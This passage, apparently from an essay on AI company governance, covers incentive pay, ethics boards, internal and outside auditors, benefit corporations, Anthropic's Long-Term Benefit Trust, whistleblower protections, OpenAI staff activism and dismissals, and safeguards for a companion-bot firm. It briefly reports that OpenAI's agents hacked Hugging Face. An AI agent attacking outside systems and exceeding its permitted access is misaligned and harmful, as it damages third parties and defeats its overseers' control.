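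The companion firm would make a similar mistake if it paid a bonus for few reports of dependence, since the easiest way to reduce reports is to stop looking for dependence. Under Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, paying testers a flat salary avoids this problem. The board could delay part of each executive's bonus for a few years and cancel that part if serious harm came to light.

### Ethics boards and internal auditors

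*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) sets out the choices a company has to make: the board's responsibilities, its legal structure, its members, how it makes decisions and whether they are binding, and its resources. It does not recommend one design for every company. Google's council collapsed over its membership, and Axon's board lasted much longer but could only advise.

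An oversight body with binding powers can restrain a company only on the matters those powers cover. Meta funds its Oversight Board through a trust and has agreed to obey the board's rulings on whether particular posts should stay on its platforms. In January 2025 Meta relaxed its rules on hateful speech and ended its fact-checking programme in the United States. The board later criticised the company for acting hastily, but it had no power to reverse these policy changes.

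Schuett has also argued that developers of the most advanced models need internal auditors, who check whether the company's safety procedures work and report to the board of directors instead of the chief executive. Without them, a board may hear only what managers choose to tell it. OpenAI's directors learned from an employee that Microsoft had tested GPT-4 without approval, and an auditor with access to release records might have told them sooner. Schuett concedes that auditors add friction, that senior managers may gain influence over them, and that they may fail to recognise a bad practice.

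### Outside reviewers and investors' checks

Outside reviewers often depend on the company for fees or access, though not for a career. The best evidence comes from factories in Gujarat, India, which used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. The auditors tended to report readings just below the legal limit. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) randomly moved some factories to a system in which they could not choose their auditors, a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, and a second team rechecked some readings. Auditors under this system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the limit, and the factories reduced their pollution.

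AI companies mostly still choose their own reviewers. After OpenAI's agents hacked the software company Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI let two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, examine internal records. NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) says their report revealed much about the scale of the attack, although the two organisations called the investigation "brief". In September Sam Altman promised wider access for outside evaluators. A company that grants access voluntarily can narrow it later, and reviewers who want to be invited back have a reason to be tactful. The Gujarat trial suggests that a law should let someone other than the company choose and pay the reviewers.

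Investors can review a company before they fund it. Project Liberty Institute and its partners published a due diligence toolkit to address investors' lack of expertise. Its questions cover a startup's strengths, its possible blind spots, and whether its choice of data and suppliers could create hidden problems. They consulted investors on three continents, but published no evidence that the questions had changed any startup's conduct. Many of the questions concern the startup's own resilience, and an investor who finds a problem can still buy the shares. An investment contract that delayed any retention target until the bot had passed its dependence tests would protect the companion firm better.

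### Benefit corporations and non-profit control

Some companies try to limit investors' power through their legal form. Directors of a public benefit corporation must balance profit against its public purpose. This duty gives them a defence if they turn down a profitable project, but it doesn't require them to turn it down. In Delaware, where Anthropic is incorporated, only shareholders can sue directors for neglecting the balance, not the public that is supposed to benefit. In a listed company, those shareholders must own 2% of the shares or shares worth $2 million, whichever is less.

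Owners can also give up a company's benefit corporation status. Elon Musk's xAI began as a Nevada benefit corporation in 2023 but had dropped the status by May 2024, CNBC reported in 2025.

Non-profit control is stronger in theory because the controlling body has no shareholders. But Fortune (2023) attributed the defeat of OpenAI's board that year to the threat that skilled staff would leave. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with state officials that directors would consider only its mission, not profits, in safety and security decisions. But all but one of the non-profit's directors also sat on the company's board at the time, so they were largely supervising themselves.

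### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

Anthropic created the Long-Term Benefit Trust so that people with no financial stake in the company would choose most of its directors. The trust owns a special class of shares, Class T. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), these shares would let the trustees elect one of five directors at first, then two and eventually three. Anthropic says the trust has five trustees, with experience in fields such as AI safety, national security and public policy. They can remove the directors they elect, and they advise the board and senior managers.

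The original design let a large enough supermajority of shareholders change the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic meant this as protection against misconduct by the trustees, but investors could also have used it against trustees who were doing their job.

After the 2026 listing, the Trust still elects most of the board, while the founders hold a majority of votes on most other matters. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) points out that this concentrates authority in a small group whose judgement customers and ordinary shareholders have little power to correct. If the founders came to favour speed, the Trust would be the main check on them.

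Apart from its powers over Anthropic's risk reports, the Trust has to act through the directors it elects. Its early choices included Jay Kreps, who ran a software company, and Reed Hastings, a founder of Netflix. Experienced executives may be better at questioning managers, but they might also share managers' assumptions about growth.

It offers much less protection against suppliers and creditors. Broadcom supplies Anthropic with computing equipment, offers to finance some of the payments, and bought about $1 billion of its shares on 20 November (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*). Google bought about $10 billion of shares, which halved the $20 billion in financing that Anthropic could later request from it. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicted that the company would spend years asking investors for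 patience while it lost billions of dollars.

Nobody outside Anthropic has seen the Trust tested in an open conflict with the company's managers. If its directors dismissed Dario Amodei, they would be using the same kind of legal authority that OpenAI's board had in 2023, and they would need the same cooperation from staff and suppliers.

### Protecting whistleblowers

Employees are often the first to know about a broken promise, but they may lose their jobs if they report it. Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing staff to sign agreements not to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. It dropped the practice after journalists exposed it. The next month, 13 current and former employees of AI companies called for an end to such agreements, an anonymous way to report risks to boards and regulators, and protection for staff who go public when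 other channels fail.

California's SB 53, which took effect in 2026, protects employees whose work involves serious safety risks if they report a catastrophic danger or a violation of the law. The largest developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for these reports and tell the employee each month what they have done in response. If an employee shows that reporting contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway.

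The law protects only reports to the state attorney general, federal authorities, managers and certain colleagues, not reports to private researchers or the press. The danger reported must also be catastrophic, which the law defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, from one incident. The law would probably not protect an engineer at the companion firm who revealed that its bot made teenagers dependent.

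### OpenAI's staff and the second $25 million

Employees can also act together, which makes it harder to punish any one of them. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against the company's work on AI for military drones. Google let the contract expire and published its pledge not to build AI for weapons. It dropped the pledge in 2025.

OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna, gave $25 million in 2025 to Leading the Future, a political fund that supports candidates opposed to strict AI regulation. The fund said the couple would give another $25 million in 2026. Brockman described the donation as personal, but some employees saw it as an attempt by OpenAI's leadership to block regulation, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026).

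At a meeting in May, employees pressed OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, to clarify the company's links to the fund, one of them told Transformer for *OpenAI isn't being consistently candid about Leading the Future*. On 1 June OpenAI said that no outside political group spoke for it. *How employees forced OpenAI's president to back down* (Lovely, 2026) reports that another executive, Jason Kwon, had shown staff the statement in advance. About ten days later Brockman wrote to staff that the fund had become "so much of a distraction for people here" and that he had no plans to give more.

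Brockman's message is good evidence that staff opposition mattered, since he wrote it before the public knew about his decision and mentioned the effect on colleagues. But the money the fund had expected by the end of March had not arrived, so he may have had doubts before the May meeting, perhaps because of earlier complaints or for unrelated reasons. He also told an interviewer in May that he disagreed with some of the fund's spending.

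In the same period, after employees objected to OpenAI's support for an Illinois bill that would have shielded AI companies from liability, the company dropped that bill and endorsed a stricter one. A spokesperson told Curi (2026, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*) that OpenAI based its positions on what it saw in its own technology, not on internal debate.

Staff did not defeat the fund, which also received $50 million from Andreessen Horowitz and its founders. Fearn (2026) reports in *OpenAI Employees Are Funding a Political Fight Against Their Own President* that seven OpenAI employees gave more than $215,000 to a rival fund that supports tighter safety rules. That is less than 1% of what the Brockmans had already given, so the employees had far more influence inside the company than through their donations.

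### Three dismissals

On 1 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang, who all worked on safety or on making models follow human intentions. All three had recently written on X about the dangers of AI. Korbak had posted on 11 September that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did, and very happy to be allowed to say so.

OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information more than once, and not only in their work with an outside evaluator. A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns."

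The three gave a different account on X. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety groups. He denied sharing any trade secrets. Korbak, who was the technical contact for the METR investigation, said OpenAI objected to how he had communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. Wang said the stated reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She said she had once needed access for her work and had been unable to get the IT department to remove it.

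Outsiders cannot determine why OpenAI dismissed the three employees without seeing the records. More than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter in July calling for slower development, and OpenAI did not dismiss everyone who criticised it. It also had a legitimate interest in controlling who read executives' email and what information left the company. But two of the three had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI dismissed them for speaking candidly to the investigators it had invited, it weakened its outside review. OpenAI could make its account more credible by letting an independent lawyer examine the evidence and publish a conclusion.

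The dismissals could discourage others, whatever the reason for them. The three warned that colleagues would be afraid to work closely with outside safety groups. OpenAI said it agreed with their recommendations, including that it keep working with such groups. SB 53 might not help the three much, because METR is a private organisation and X is a public website.

### Whether staff should have this power

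OpenAI's researchers have influence because they are hard to replace. Companies have offered the most sought-after researchers pay worth hundreds of millions of dollars. One OpenAI investor told Curi that AI companies can keep such people only if they take safety seriously and accept regulation. The risk of losing staff gave this investor a financial reason to support restraint.

However, the public did not elect these researchers and cannot remove them. A source close to the Trump administration complained to Curi that the researchers had "neutered" OpenAI, although a White House official called the company an incredible partner. Researchers also complicated Anthropic's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. Some of the objections to a chief executive influencing government policy also apply to a few dozen wealthy scientists doing so.

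Staff influence is therefore a form of pressure, no more accountable than pressure from investors, and it does not always protect a company's ethical goals. When OpenAI's employees threatened to leave in 2023, they were not trying to enforce a published safety commitment, and many of them had shares to sell.

Employees have the strongest case when they ask a company to keep a promise it has already published. Outsiders can read the promise and judge whether the company is breaking it, and the employees are not imposing a policy of their own. When employees want a new policy, such as support for a particular law, their expertise is a reason to listen to them but does not entitle them to decide. They can make their influence easier to judge by publishing their demands and disclosing what they stand to gain.

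### Safeguards for the companion firm

The companion firm's first task is to make its promise specific enough to enforce. It could publish a test in which volunteers use each new version for a month and report how much time they spend with other people. No version could go on sale if its heaviest users fared clearly worse than people who did not use the bot. Before deciding on this test or the bot's purpose, the firm would consult parents, teenagers and former users in sessions run by an outside facilitator, and publish its answers to their main objections.

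A staff clinical psychologist would have to approve every release, and nobody else could sign instead. Only the board could dismiss the psychologist, and it would have to publish its reasons. A university would choose an outside team to repeat some of the tests, and the firm would pay a fixed fee into a fund in advance. Any employee could take concerns to that team without the firm's permission.

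These safeguards support one another. A psychologist working alone might approve a doubtful version to avoid conflict, but would be less likely to do so if outsiders might repeat the test. The outside team could find a problem but could not stop the launch without the psychologist. Both would depend on employees to tell them if engineers had changed the bot after it was tested.

Each of the four original pressures also needs an answer of its own.

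| Pressure | Additional safeguard | What could still defeat it |
|---|---|---|
| An investor wants higher retention | Investment terms under which retention targets apply only to versions that pass the test | The firm runs short of cash and has to accept worse terms |
| A phone maker wants an early launch | A contract that makes the launch date depend on the psychologist's approval | The phone maker chooses a rival that asks for no such condition |
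| A ministry wants users' conversations | A promise of confidentiality, and a system that stores as little as possible | A law forces the firm to keep conversations and hand them over |
| Users want more flattery | Ratings a month later, with separate results for the heaviest users | Users prefer a more flattering rival and leave |

The firm should negotiate the contract terms first, while it still has money and other potential partners. The terms cost little at that stage, and a condition both sides have signed is harder to abandon under pressure than an internal policy. Month-long tests are more expensive and would delay every major release, so the firm might reserve them for changes to the bot's personality or training and use shorter tests for other releases.

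In three of the four rows, a less careful rival could make the pressure worse, and the firm cannot impose its safeguards on rivals. An app store could, by requiring every companion bot to pass an independent test for user dependence before sale. The firm would then lose less by testing carefully, but it would have to trust the store to enforce the rule against the store's most profitable apps.
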